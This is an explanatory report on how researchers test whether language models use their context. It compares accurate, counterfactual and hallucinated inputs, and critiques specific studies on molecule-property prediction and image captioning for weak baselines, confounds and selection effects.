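# Comparing Accurate and Hallucinated Inputs to Test How Language Models Use Context

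## What it means for a model to use its context

A language model answers a question by continuing the text in its input, which usually contains more than the question. A search system may add passages, a captioning step may add a description of a picture, and a model that reasons in writing adds its own earlier steps. Everything in the input besides the task itself is the *context*. One way to test whether a model's answer depends on the context, and on which parts of it, is to run the model twice on the same task and compare the answers. One run uses accurate context, and the other uses context that contains invented or deliberately altered claims.

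A small example shows why the second run is necessary. Suppose the input reads "The capital of Poland is Warsaw. What is the capital of Poland?" and the model answers Warsaw. It may have taken the answer from the first sentence, or it may have ignored that sentence and recalled the fact from its training data, where it appeared many times. Researchers call the knowledge a model stores in its weights during training, and can recall without context, its *parametric knowledge*. When context and parametric knowledge support the same answer, the answer doesn't show which one the model used. Asking more questions of the same sort doesn't help, because a model could answer them all correctly without using the passages.

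Changing "Warsaw" to "London" in the prompt makes the in-context answer differ from the memorized one. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) did this with 248 countries, pairing each with every other country's capital to make about 63,000 prompts. They gave the prompts to GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small, older models, and counted how often the reply contained the memorized city (Warsaw) and how often it contained the in-context one (London). Larger models gave the memorized city more often.

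If the model answers London, the sentence very probably changed its output. Warsaw is harder to interpret, because the sentence may have had no effect, or it may have pushed the model towards London without changing its answer. London is also not simply a mistake. Yu and colleagues point out that the prompt is ambiguous, since a user who supplies fresh news wants the model to prefer the context, while a user whose documents contain planted falsehoods wants it to prefer its prior knowledge. The neutral term for answering London is *context following*, which means giving the answer the context supports, whether or not it is true.

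Even this test needs a check on what the model knew beforehand. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models and added other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a given book. The smaller models almost never gave the real author when the context named a different one. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author 0% of the time even without the misleading sentence, so their results don't show that they favored context over memory. Models above roughly 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of capitals unaided, so for them the capitals test did set context against memory.

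### Kinds of input, and three meanings of "faithful"

The London sentence is a *counterfactual input*, meaning text in which an experimenter has replaced a true statement with a chosen false one. In one example from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited a longer passage the same way. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, then asked a model whom the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered Germany.

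A *hallucinated input* is added text, written by a model, that contains claims its source does not support. A *faithful input* is added text that agrees with its source, which may be an image, a molecule, a record or the established facts. An unsupported claim can still be true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) compared machine-written summaries with the BBC articles behind them. One summary dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but still a hallucination, because the article never mentioned the year. This was rare with the systems of that time, since over 90% of the material the summaries brought in from outside the article was wrong, but it shows that a hallucinated text can point towards the right answer.

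A *fictitious input* is about invented entities. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) rewrote Wikipedia excerpts on famous subjects, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones of the same type. A model can neither remember such a text nor contradict it from memory, so fictitious inputs are useful for separating the effect of falsehood from that of unfamiliarity.

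The word "faithful" is ambiguous because the literature uses it for three relations. Maynez and colleagues apply it to a text that is true to its source. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) apply it to a model's output that is true to its context, even if the context includes the false claim that wood is magnetic. They distinguish "faithfulness hallucination", an answer that contradicts the context, from "factual hallucination", an answer that contradicts the facts about the world. The two terms are easy to confuse, and a later passage of the same paper swaps them.

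The remaining use concerns explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, whether or not people find it convincing. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on indirect measures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Different measures can give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls this an open validation problem. Some works use two of the meanings together. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) begins with output that agrees with its input and then turns to stated reasoning that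 reflects the actual reasoning.

The first two meanings describe much the same relation between a text and the material behind it, and they are easy to confuse when one model's output becomes the next run's input. A model that reads an invented caption and answers accordingly is "faithful" to an "unfaithful" text. From here on, this report uses *faithful* only for input texts. It describes outputs as following the context or not, and stated reasoning as reflecting the model's computation or not.

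### One item, three runs

The basic design takes a single item (a question, an image to classify, a molecule whose property the model must predict) and runs the model on it under three conditions: with no added text, with a faithful text, and with a hallucinated text. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIVE*, formalize it this way for their experiments with image captions. Score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Write fᵢ for the score on item i with the faithful text and hᵢ for the score with the hallucinated text. Over n items,

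H minus F = (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ − fᵢ)

which is simply accuracy with hallucinated text minus accuracy with faithful text, on the same items. A value of −0.10 means that the model got ten fewer items right per hundred when the text was hallucinated.

H minus F leaves out the *no-context baseline*, which is the run with no added text. Suppose a model scores 60% unaided. If it then scores 70% with faithful text and 60% with hallucinated text, H minus F is −10 points; the faithful text helped and the hallucinated text made no net difference. If it instead scores 60% with faithful text and 50% with hallucinated text, H minus F is again −10 points, but the faithful text made no net difference and the hallucinated text did harm. Someone deciding whether to put generated descriptions into a product would need the baseline to tell these cases apart.

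Accurate and hallucinated inputs should be compared on the same items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains why with an exam analogy. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may just have been easier. Giving both candidates the same exam rules out that explanation. Tighidet and colleagues fault an earlier benchmark, CofCa, for comparing factual and fictitious texts using different questions for each, so that differences between the questions could account for the whole reported gap.

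In symbols, suppose the score on an item is the sum of dᵢ, how easy the item is for this model, and a contribution from the text, tᵢ. Subtracting one run from the other gives

(dᵢ + tᵢ with hallucinated text) − (dᵢ + tᵢ with faithful text)

and dᵢ cancels. Real scores needn't add up so neatly, since a text may matter more on hard items than on easy ones, but whatever the two runs share drops out.

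The cancellation also makes the estimate more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of an average paired difference, which for the two inputs here is

(Var(h) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(h, f)) / n

The covariance is positive when the same items tend to be hard in both runs, and this reduces the uncertainty. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both runs, with a correlation of 0.5, each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so pairing halves the sum in the brackets from 1/6 to 1/12. Miller works through the same case but reports a reduction of one third because of an arithmetic slip. Miller compares two models on one set of questions, but the arithmetic is the same for one model on two inputs.

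The difference between the two values of tᵢ doesn't cancel, and each value is a whole text. The two texts may differ in truth, but also in length, vocabulary, how confident they sound, or how directly they bear on the question. Running the same item twice doesn't remove any of these differences.

### Accuracy, answers and supported answers

H minus F measures a difference in accuracy, but researchers often read it as a measure of context use. When the text changes, the model's accuracy may change, its answer may change, or its answer may change to the one the new text supports.

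In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the loss of accuracy from the rate of changed answers for image classifiers that see a clean picture and then a degraded copy. Some images go from right to wrong (harmful flips), some from wrong to right (corrections), and some from one wrong label to another (changed errors). The rate of changed answers counts all three. The loss of accuracy equals harmful flips minus corrections, so the two offset each other, and changed errors don't affect it.

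Neither quantity shows which answer the model changed to. To measure that, the experimenter has to know in advance which answer each text supports. When the hallucinated or counterfactual text supports a specific wrong answer, that answer is called the *lure*. The table below gives invented results for 100 items.

| Items | With faithful text | With hallucinated text | Answer changed? | Changed to the answer the hallucinated text supports? |
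|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | right | right | no | no |
| 12 | right | wrong: the lure | yes | yes |
| 12 | wrong | right: the text happens to support it | yes | yes |
| 14 | wrong | wrong: the lure | yes | yes |
| 4 | wrong | wrong: another answer, not the lure | yes | no |
| 10 | wrong | the same wrong answer | no | no |

Accuracy is 60% with either text, so H minus F is zero, but the model still responded to the texts. Its answer changed on 42 items, and on 38 of those it changed to the answer that the hallucinated text supports. He and colleagues report that hallucinated captions often raised accuracy on image tasks, so the third row is less contrived than it may look. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the same average difference between paired results can come from small gains on most tasks or from a few large reversals.

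The opposite error is to count every changed answer as evidence that the model followed its context. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that their models had answered correctly with the original passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with a substitute. Models trained on the Natural Questions dataset rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and they gave the original answer in up to a fifth of cases. Much of the remainder was a third answer that neither the passage nor the original question supported. The edit affected those outputs, but the models had not adopted the answer in the edited passage.

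A changed answer may be due to chance rather than the text. Models usually sample their replies with some randomness, and Wang calls the resulting variation in answers to a fixed question prediction noise. Some of the 42 changes in the table might have appeared if the experimenter had run the faithful text again. A model guessing blindly among four options would also pick the lure a quarter of the time. The 38 items are impressive only if they well exceed the numbers expected from rerunning the faithful text and from blind guessing.

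Several benchmarks therefore score context following separately. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) give a model 1 point whenever it produces the answer that a relevant passage promotes, true or false, and 0 otherwise. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) sort each reply into the correct answer, the lure, an abstention or some other wrong answer. They advise reporting the rates together, because a model that abstains more will choose the lure less often without getting more questions right. In the counterfactual part of FaithEval, the answer scored as correct is the one the false passage supports, so high accuracy means strong context following. By contrast, accuracy in H minus F always refers to the true answer.

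The text can also shift a model's output probabilities without changing its answer. The probability of "London" might rise from almost zero to 40% while the model still answers "Warsaw". Hagström and colleagues measure such shifts with a second, continuous score, which requires access to the model's output probabilities. One way to locate the shift inside the network is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another.

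### Confounds

A *confound* is anything besides truth that differs between the two inputs and could explain the difference in output. Fouilhé and colleagues showed that unrelated text can be one. They took prompts of the Poland–London kind and inserted a paragraph about plant-cell biology, with no countries or capitals in it, between the false sentence and the question. The false claim stayed the same, but adding about 128 tokens (word pieces) of this filler raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B gave the in-context city from 29% to 93%.

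If the hallucinated texts in an experiment are a few sentences longer than the faithful ones, as they may easily be because invented detail takes up room, the extra length alone could cause a gap between the two conditions. Experimenters can't subtract a standard allowance for length, because its effect varies between models. The same filler lowered the rate of in-context answers by up to 28 points in the Qwen3 family and 39 points in Ministral-3. Experimenters therefore have to measure the effect on the model they are testing, through a further run with *neutral text*, which is added text that matches the others in length and style but carries no information about the answer.

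## Invented molecule descriptions and chemical property prediction

In *Hallucinations Can Improve Large Language Models in Drug Discovery*, Yuan and Färber (2025) asked seven language models yes/no questions about molecules. Six of the seven scored higher with some error-filled description in the prompt than with no description.

The models received each molecule as a SMILES string, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as a line of text. Ethanol is CCO, which means two carbon atoms followed by an oxygen, with the hydrogens left implicit. The string specifies the molecule's structure, but working out what the molecule does in the human body from that structure takes chemical knowledge.

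Yuan and Färber gave each string to a language model, told it that it was an expert in drug discovery, and asked for a description in natural language. They then put the string and the description into a new prompt, followed by a question, and compared the probabilities that the answering model gave to "Yes" and "No". The questions came from five public datasets and asked whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication (HIV), crosses the blood-brain barrier (BBBP), failed clinical trials because it was toxic (ClinTox), has side effects on the reproductive system or breast (SIDER), or may disturb the mitochondrial membrane (Tox21). Each of the seven models both wrote descriptions and answered questions, which makes 49 pairings of describing and answering models.

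The no-context baseline here is the string alone. For a faithful input, Yuan and Färber used descriptions from MolT5, a model trained to translate molecules into text. A revised version of the paper added facts from PubChem, a public chemical database. To check that the other descriptions were hallucinated, they used an automatic consistency checker to compare them with MolT5's. The checker's average scores ranged from 7.4% for Llama-3-8B to 20.9% for ChemLLM, a model trained on chemistry.

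### The scores

Plain accuracy would mislead on these datasets. Only 175 of the 4,113 HIV molecules inhibit the virus, so a model that always answered No would be right 96% of the time. Yuan and Färber report ROC-AUC instead. Pick one molecule that has the property and one that doesn't, both at random. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model gives the higher "Yes" score to the molecule that has it. With P positive and N negative molecules,

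ROC-AUC = (1 / (P × N)) × Σ (1 if s⁺ > s⁻, ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the two scores and the sum runs over all pairs. On a scale of 0 to 100, a perfect ranking scores 100 and guessing scores 50. A score of 0 means that the model ranked every pair backwards.

The table shows ROC-AUC averaged over the five datasets. The "average writer" column and the bottom row are simple averages of the published scores.

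| Model answering | String alone | MolT5 description | PubChem facts | Hallucinated description, average writer | Hallucinated description, best writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2 | 54.7 | 60.7 | 54.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 46.3 | 64.1 | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 53.1 | 62.3 | 53.1 | 59.4 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1 | 43.9 | 45.5 | 49.6 | 53.7 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.3 | 48.3 | 54.7 | 47.4 | 51.3 |
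| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 65.0 | 50.3 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 47.8 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| All seven | 50.6 | 50.1 | 58.3 | 51.5 | 56.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, rising from 41.7 with the string alone to 57.5 with Llama-3's descriptions, 60.1 with GPT-3.5's, and 64.1 with PubChem facts. Falcon3-Mamba was the only model that scored higher with the best hallucinated description than with PubChem facts, and its PubChem score was 45.5, still below chance.

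The last column makes the hallucinated text look better than it is, because it picks the best of seven writers after seeing the results. If all seven sets of descriptions were useless and each scored 50 with an independent standard error of 2.5 points, the best would still score about 53. That standard error is about right for an average over these datasets. Averaged over all writers and readers, hallucinated descriptions scored 0.9 points higher than the bare string.

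There is also some doubt about which model wrote which descriptions. The paper lists the same set of consistency scores under both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the main results, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.6 with its own descriptions, but it scored between 54.2 and 57.1 with its own descriptions in a separate test of sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is. If the labels in the main results are swapped, the 57.5 came from Llama-3.1-8B using its own descriptions.

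### Baselines below chance

With the string alone, three of the seven models score clearly below 50, GPT-4o scores almost exactly 50, and the other three score above 50. Adding hallucinated descriptions raises the score above the string-only result in 21 of 28 pairings for the first four models, and in 2 of 21 for the other three.

A uniform bias toward answering Yes or No cannot explain the weak models' low ROC-AUC scores, so added text could not have raised the scores just by correcting such a bias. Raising every "Yes" score by the same amount leaves the ranking of molecules, and therefore the ROC-AUC, unchanged. A model that gives every molecule the same score gets exactly 50, and a result below 50 means that the model tends to rank molecules backwards. Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.1 on HIV with the string alone. For a model that guesses, the standard error is √((P + N + 1) / (12 × P × N)),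 where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative molecules. That is about 2.2 points on this dataset, so 38.1 is too low to be chance.

A backwards ranking still contains information. Swapping Yes and No in all of Llama-3.1-8B's string-only answers would raise its score from 41.7 to 58.3, slightly higher than its score with Llama-3's descriptions.

Irrelevant text would also raise a score below 50, because it adds random variation to the "Yes" scores, which pulls ROC-AUC towards 50 from either side. The table fits this pattern fairly well. The models range from 41.7 to 61.2 with the string alone, but only from 47.4 to 54.5 with the average hallucinated description. However, random variation can't lift a model past 50, so it could explain at most 8.3 of the 15.8 points that Llama-3.1-8B gained with Llama-3's descriptions, leaving 7.5 unexplained.

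Part of the remainder may be luck. ClinTox accounts for 6.6 of the 15.8 points, and only 11 of its 148 test molecules failed for toxicity. Moving one of those from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the ClinTox score by 9 points.

The HIV results are the paper's best evidence that a largely wrong description can help. With GPT-3.5's descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.7, which is far above chance on more than 4,000 molecules and higher than the 58.9 it scored with PubChem facts. But this doesn't show that the descriptions supplied missing knowledge. Llama-3-8B, the previous release in the same family, scored 67.8 on HIV from the string alone, and every set of hallucinated descriptions lowered that score. The descriptions may only have changed how Llama-3.1-8B responded to strings it could already partly interpret.

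Yuan and Färber also compared Llama models of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and concluded that larger models make better use of hallucinated text. All four start between 40.7 and 46.9, so the comparison has the same weakness. The smallest model gained 13.8 points from GPT-3.5's hallucinated descriptions and the same amount from MolT5's reference descriptions.

### Texts from different sources

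H minus F, calculated with ROC-AUC instead of accuracy, averages +1.4 points with MolT5 as the faithful input and −6.8 points with PubChem. The sign depends on which text counts as faithful, and neither figure isolates the effect of the text being true.

MolT5's descriptions are a model's output, and nobody had checked them molecule by molecule. According to *Improving Large Molecular Language Model via Relation-aware Multimodal Collaboration* (2026), models that describe molecules often make factual errors, and even the reference texts used to grade them can lack molecular precision. A low consistency score therefore shows that a description differs from MolT5's, not that it is wrong about the molecule. A correct remark about a drug's use would lower the score if MolT5 hadn't made it. The 2026 paper proposes a more direct measure, the fraction of molecular entities mentioned in a description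 that are wrong or absent from the molecule. *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage* (2025) describes a benchmark for the same problem. The benchmark uses an entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, so its results still depend on having good descriptions to compare against.

MolT5's reference descriptions didn't help the models much either. The models averaged 50.1 with them and 50.6 without them, so a hallucinated description could beat this "accurate" text just by lowering scores less.

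PubChem is a better source of facts, but it has its own confound because its text names the compound. A model that reads the name of a well-known antiviral can recall from training that the drug works against HIV, without using the structural facts. Some of PubChem's lead may therefore come from this recalled knowledge. PubChem also lacks entries for some of the molecules, and if its scores leave them out, they don't cover the same items as the other columns.

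The hallucinated descriptions differ from both references in length, style and content. They run to as many as 256 tokens, often mention possible uses of the compound, and draw on the writing model's own knowledge. GPT-4o's descriptions raised the average score by 4.1 points over the bare string, while Falcon3-Mamba's lowered it by 1.7, although the checker gave the two similarly low consistency scores (7.9% and 9.4%). The amount of hallucination, as the checker measures it, therefore doesn't explain why one model's descriptions helped and the other's didn't. The temperature test doesn't settle the matter, because consistency changed little, from 7.9% at the lowest temperature to 6.8% at the highest.

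### Structural errors as "implicit counterfactuals"

Yuan and Färber suggest that the errors themselves can help the model. They call the descriptions "implicit counterfactuals" because a wrong description presents a slightly different molecule, which may help the model refine its representation of the real one. To find out which errors help most, they collected 18,872 cases in which a hallucinated description led Falcon3-Mamba to the right answer with more confidence than any baseline did. They then used a language model to sort the errors by type. About 85% were errors about structure, such as a plausible but wrong description of the molecule's rings or chemical groups. Another 12% were guesses about biological activity.

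The 85% means little without a base rate. The prompt asks for a description of a molecule, so most errors are probably structural whether or not the description helps. If structural errors also make up 85% of the unhelpful cases, the type of error has nothing to do with the benefit.

Choosing cases by their outcome causes a further problem, because a skew towards one answer does matter here. A description that only made Falcon3-Mamba more confident in "No" would count as beneficial for every molecule whose correct answer is No. The published shares are close to what this would produce. On HIV, where 96% of the correct answers are No, descriptions from six of the seven writers counted as beneficial for 78% to 92% of molecules. On BBBP, where 33 of 205 correct answers are No, the share ranged from 16% to 27% across writers. For two writers it was 16.1%, the same as the share of No answers.

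In the first version of the paper, Yuan and Färber offered a different explanation after looking at the model's attention scores in a case study. They proposed that the descriptions contain true but unrelated material, such as suggested uses for a compound, which happens to help. If so, the errors contribute nothing, and the descriptions should work at least as well without them.

A few extra conditions would distinguish between these explanations. The easiest is to shuffle the descriptions, so that each molecule gets one that the same model wrote for a different molecule, which keeps source, style and typical length the same. If the gain remains, the descriptions can't be working as hypotheses about the molecule in question. A chemist could also correct the structural errors in a sample of descriptions, changing nothing else. If the errors help, scores should fall after the correction. Neutral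 text would show how much adding any text affects scores. The models that scored below chance could also be asked the opposite question, whether a molecule *fails* to cross the blood-brain barrier. A model that gives its highest "Yes" scores to the same molecules both times is responding to something in the strings other than the property.

### Later experiments on chemistry questions

*PHRBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models reason from false premises, used the same model, GPT-4o, to write one true statement and ten false ones for each of 120 chemistry questions, 50 of them from BBBP. The instructions for the true and false statements were nearly identical, and each false statement was meant to contain a single error. All 18 models did worse on chemistry with the false statements, by an average of 6.6 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 31.9% to 20.8% and Llama-3.1-8B from 13.0% to 11.2%.

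These results are evidence against a general benefit from false chemistry, but they don't directly refute Yuan and Färber. The false input here is a single premise rather than a long, mostly wrong description. It is also compared with a true statement rather than with no statement, so the drop may partly reflect help from the true one. For example, in a question about which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point, the true statement is that branching can weaken the forces between molecules, which nearly reveals the answer. The false statement is that branching raises the boiling point.

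Some baselines are very low here too. If the BBBP questions keep their yes/no form, a model that guessed on those 50 questions and got everything else wrong would score about 21%. Six of the 18 models scored below that even with the true statement.

He and colleagues came closer to replicating Yuan and Färber's experiment. They used almost the same prompt, but generated both the faithful and the hallucinated description of each molecule with it. On BBBP, the hallucinated descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 6.7 points, but lowered GPT-3.5's by 3.2 points and that of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by 13.8 points.

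## Accurate and hallucinated image captions drawn from one prompt

The molecule descriptions came from different sources, so the accurate and hallucinated texts differed in many ways besides accuracy. He and colleagues removed the difference in source by generating both texts from the same prompt. Their results were mixed on the blood-brain barrier task, which was only one of nine. On the four tasks with images, the hallucinated text usually gave higher accuracy than the accurate text, sometimes by more than 15 points.

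### How one prompt yields both captions

One of the image tasks is to classify skin lesions as melanoma or benign, using close-up photographs from the ISIC collection. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, first receives a photograph and an instruction to describe it, along with a statement that the model is an expert in examining skin lesions. The model writes several captions with the same prompt, sampling temperature and length limit. The captions differ because the sampling is random, and some contain claims that the photograph doesn't support.

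Three detectors that rely on a language model then label every caption as faithful or hallucinated. One splits the caption into separate claims and checks each one, another gives a single verdict on the whole caption, and the last writes two paraphrases to clarify the caption's meaning before judging the original. Each caption gets the majority label, and an image stays in the experiment only if it has a caption of each kind. A model then answers the question twice, once with the image and the faithful caption and once with the image and the hallucinated caption.

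Two captions from one prompt can still differ in length, detail and confidence. He and colleagues sorted finished captions by content instead of editing one fact in a fixed text, so any trait that tends to accompany unsupported claims is also more common in the hallucinated group. The sorting also drops every image whose captions all received the same label, so the results describe images that the model captions inconsistently. These images may be harder to caption than average.

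### Large gains on two image tasks

The table gives percent accuracy with the faithful caption, then with the hallucinated one. GQA has general questions about everyday photographs. In Dex-Net, the question is whether a robot's gripper can hold an object, and in PlantVillage, whether a tomato leaf has early or late blight.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
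| GQA | 71.4 → 74.2 | 62.0 → 61.0 | 75.2 → 75.7 | 69.9 → 67.9 |
| Dex-Net | 53.3 → 55.8 | 50.3 → 50.7 | 49.9 → 51.2 | 51.5 → 54.1 |
| ISIC | 63.9 → 75.6 | 54.2 → 61.0 | 67.2 → 67.9 | 58.7 → 75.6 |
| PlantVillage | 62.7 → 77.4 | 55.3 → 72.5 | 62.7 → 71.0 | 67.8 → 77.7 |

H minus F is positive in 14 of the 16 cells, but the large gains are on the two diagnosis tasks, PlantVillage (+12.5 points on average) and ISIC (+9.0). The average difference is only +1.7 on Dex-Net and +0.1 on GQA. On MMStar and MMBench, two general benchmarks for vision-language models, hallucinated captions raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 4.5 and 3.2 points on average.

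The five text tasks cover peptides, molecules, C code, legal claims and logic. Across seven language models, accuracy rose in 20 of the 35 model-task pairs and fell in 15, for an average drop of 0.5 points. The largest change was on the blood-brain-barrier questions, where o3 fell from 73.3% to 59.5%. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, fell from 70.5% to 58.9% on the same questions.

He et al. define a condition with no caption, but none of their tables reports accuracy for it. The "None" column in one appendix table refers to answers whose written reasoning contained no hallucination. Without a no-caption baseline, GPT-4o's rise on PlantVillage from 62.7% with faithful captions to 77.4% with hallucinated ones could mean that the hallucinated captions helped or that the faithful ones hurt accuracy.

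### What the detectors' labels pick out

He and colleagues tested their detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models repeating common misconceptions, and on 180 hand-labelled captions, 20 from each task. The detectors were right 81.8% of the time on TruthfulQA and 83.7% of the time on the captions. TruthfulQA contains no images, so the first score is weak evidence of how well the detectors judge whether a caption matches a photograph. The caption test is more relevant, though only 80 of the 180 captions described images.

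Errors at this rate don't by themselves produce a false gain. Suppose that a share e of the captions in each group carries the wrong label, and that the mistakes are random. Then

observed H minus F = (1 − 2e) × true H minus F

With e = 0.163, the observed difference is about two thirds of the true one, so random mistakes would have made the PlantVillage gain look smaller than it was. Systematic mistakes are more serious because if the detectors tend to flag a certain kind of caption, accurate or not, H minus F partly measures the effect of that kind of caption.

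Four published case studies show what such a trait might be. In the skin-lesion case, the faithful caption lists visible features such as asymmetry and irregular borders, and the model wrongly answers that the lesion is malignant. The hallucinated caption adds a blood vessel feature that suggests seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, and the model correctly answers benign. In the tomato-leaf case, both captions mention darkened edges, but only the hallucinated one points to late blight, which is the right answer. In both cases, only the hallucinated caption points to a specific diagnosis.

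This suggests that the hallucinated captions helped because they contained a guess at the answer, although He and colleagues didn't test this inference from the case studies. An expert asked to describe a lesion may well add a probable diagnosis. A detector can't confirm a diagnosis from visible features, so it may flag the caption as hallucinated even when the diagnosis is right. The answering model then reads a guess made from the same photograph. Suppose GPT-4o followed the guess 80% of the time on PlantVillage and otherwise scored 62.7%. It would reach 77.4% if the guesses were right 81% of the time.

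The captions in the other two cases contain plain errors, but they still help because the errors make the correct answer more likely. One caption describes a depth image as a wheeled robot, which makes the object seem easy to grasp. The other mistakes a molecule's core for naphthalene, a fat-soluble structure that would help the molecule cross the blood-brain barrier.

The order of the prompt could strengthen this effect. The prompt asks for "yes" or "no" and then for step-by-step reasoning, so an ordinary model has to answer before it has written any reasoning. A caption that works towards a diagnosis supplies some of that reasoning beforehand. Models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 already reason before they answer, so they should benefit less. On the text tasks, these two lost 3.8 points on average with hallucinated text, while the other five models gained 0.8. This is weak evidence, because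 most of the loss comes from the blood-brain-barrier questions.

He and colleagues explain the gains differently. They argue that an image often leaves out information the task needs, and a faithful caption is limited to what is visible. A hallucinated caption, in their view, adds speculative possibilities that widen the range of interpretations the model considers. To support this, they converted captions to numerical vectors and measured how isolated each hallucinated caption was from the others. On all four image tasks, the captions that led to correct answers were more isolated on average than those that led to wrong ones. But isolation measures how unusual a caption is, not how many possibilities it raises. A striking lesion could produce an unusual caption and also be easy to diagnose.

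He and colleagues also analyzed the model's written reasoning. With hallucinated captions, the steps grew steadily more similar to the conclusion, and repeated runs gave much the same reasoning. Since the prompt has the model answer before giving its reasoning, the reasoning may only justify that answer.

They caution that their results are not a reason to use hallucination as a strategy, that the benchmarks may not represent real use, and that speculative cues could mislead a model in other settings.

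Two easy checks would help decide between the explanations. Someone could mark which captions suggest a diagnosis, then compare faithful and hallucinated captions within each group. A model could also answer the questions from the captions without the photographs. If the hallucinated captions still lead to better answers, they contain more information about the answer.

### What the controls rule out

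In one control, He and colleagues replaced the detectors with a random checker, which accepts or rejects captions without assessing them. H minus F shrank to between 0.2 and 1.2 points on four tasks. This rules out splitting captions into two groups as a chance cause of the gap, but it doesn't show that falsehood is the cause, because random labels remove every systematic difference between the groups, including length, confidence and amount of guesswork. Faithful-caption accuracy in the control was 73.6% on PlantVillage, higher than any faithful score in the main results. He and colleagues don't say which model produced it.

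They also reworded the prompts twice and repeated the PlantVillage and ISIC experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Hallucinated captions gave better results in every case, but the size of the gain depended on the wording. GPT-4o's gain on PlantVillage was 14.7 points with the original prompt and 28.0 and 9.9 with the two paraphrases. On ISIC, the original prompt gave both models their largest gains, and GPT-4o's fell from 11.8 points to about 5 with either paraphrase. However, these two tasks had the largest effects to begin with, and a reworded request for an expert description would still invite guesses.

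In the most direct test, He and colleagues replaced the hallucinated words that seemed to support the answer with a neutral placeholder and ran the model again. They used only items that the model had answered correctly with the hallucinated caption and wrongly with the faithful one, so accuracy before masking was close to 100%. After masking, it fell to 70% on PlantVillage, 38% on ISIC, 36% on Dex-Net and 24% on the peptide task. They conclude that the model relied on the masked words.

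But accuracy would fall on these items even if masking did nothing. Suppose that, whichever caption it reads, a model always gets 40 images out of 100 right and has an even chance on the other 60. Both captions score 70%, and neither is better. Among the 60 uncertain images, chance alone produces about

60 × ½ × ½ = 15

that the model gets right with the hallucinated caption and wrong with the faithful one. On those 15, accuracy with the hallucinated caption is 100% by selection. If the experimenter runs the same captions again with nothing masked, the model gets about half of them right. Accuracy has fallen by 50 points although nothing about the input has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: selecting items for a lucky result picks out luck that won't repeat.

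If the model's chance of getting an uncertain image right is p instead of one half, its accuracy in the rerun is p. A rerun could therefore produce any of the four published figures. If the model usually gets its uncertain images right, a rerun could produce the 70% on PlantVillage even if masking had no effect. Figures as low as 24% would require a model that is usually wrong when it is uncertain, so masking probably did have some effect on the peptide task.

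Two further runs would make the result interpretable. Rerunning the unmasked captions on the same items would measure the drop due to selection, and masking an equal number of supported words would measure the harm from gaps in the text. Even after both corrections, a remaining drop would fit either explanation, because the masked words may contain the guess.

### Temperature, length and model size

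The main results use a sampling temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 256 tokens. He and colleagues also report H minus F at other settings. The table's four temperature columns use 256-token captions, and its three length columns use a temperature of 0.6. The last column is a simple average of the seven published values.

| Task | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.6 (headline) | Temp. 0.9 | 128 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | Average |
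|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | +2.3 | −4.5 | +14.7 | +1.5 | −4.7 | +7.9 | +9.5 | +3.8 |
| ISIC | +9.3 | −5.1 | +11.8 | +3.7 | −2.1 | +1.3 | −0.5 | +2.6 |
| Dex-Net | +0.1 | +1.9 | +2.5 | +0.1 | +1.6 | −2.0 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Peptides | −4.3 | +0.1 | +3.8 | −5.0 | +0.2 | +4.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The headline setting gives the largest gain on all three image tasks. Reporting the best of several settings tends to overstate an effect, as happened in the molecule study with the best of seven writers. Averaged over all seven settings, the PlantVillage gain is about a quarter of the headline figure.

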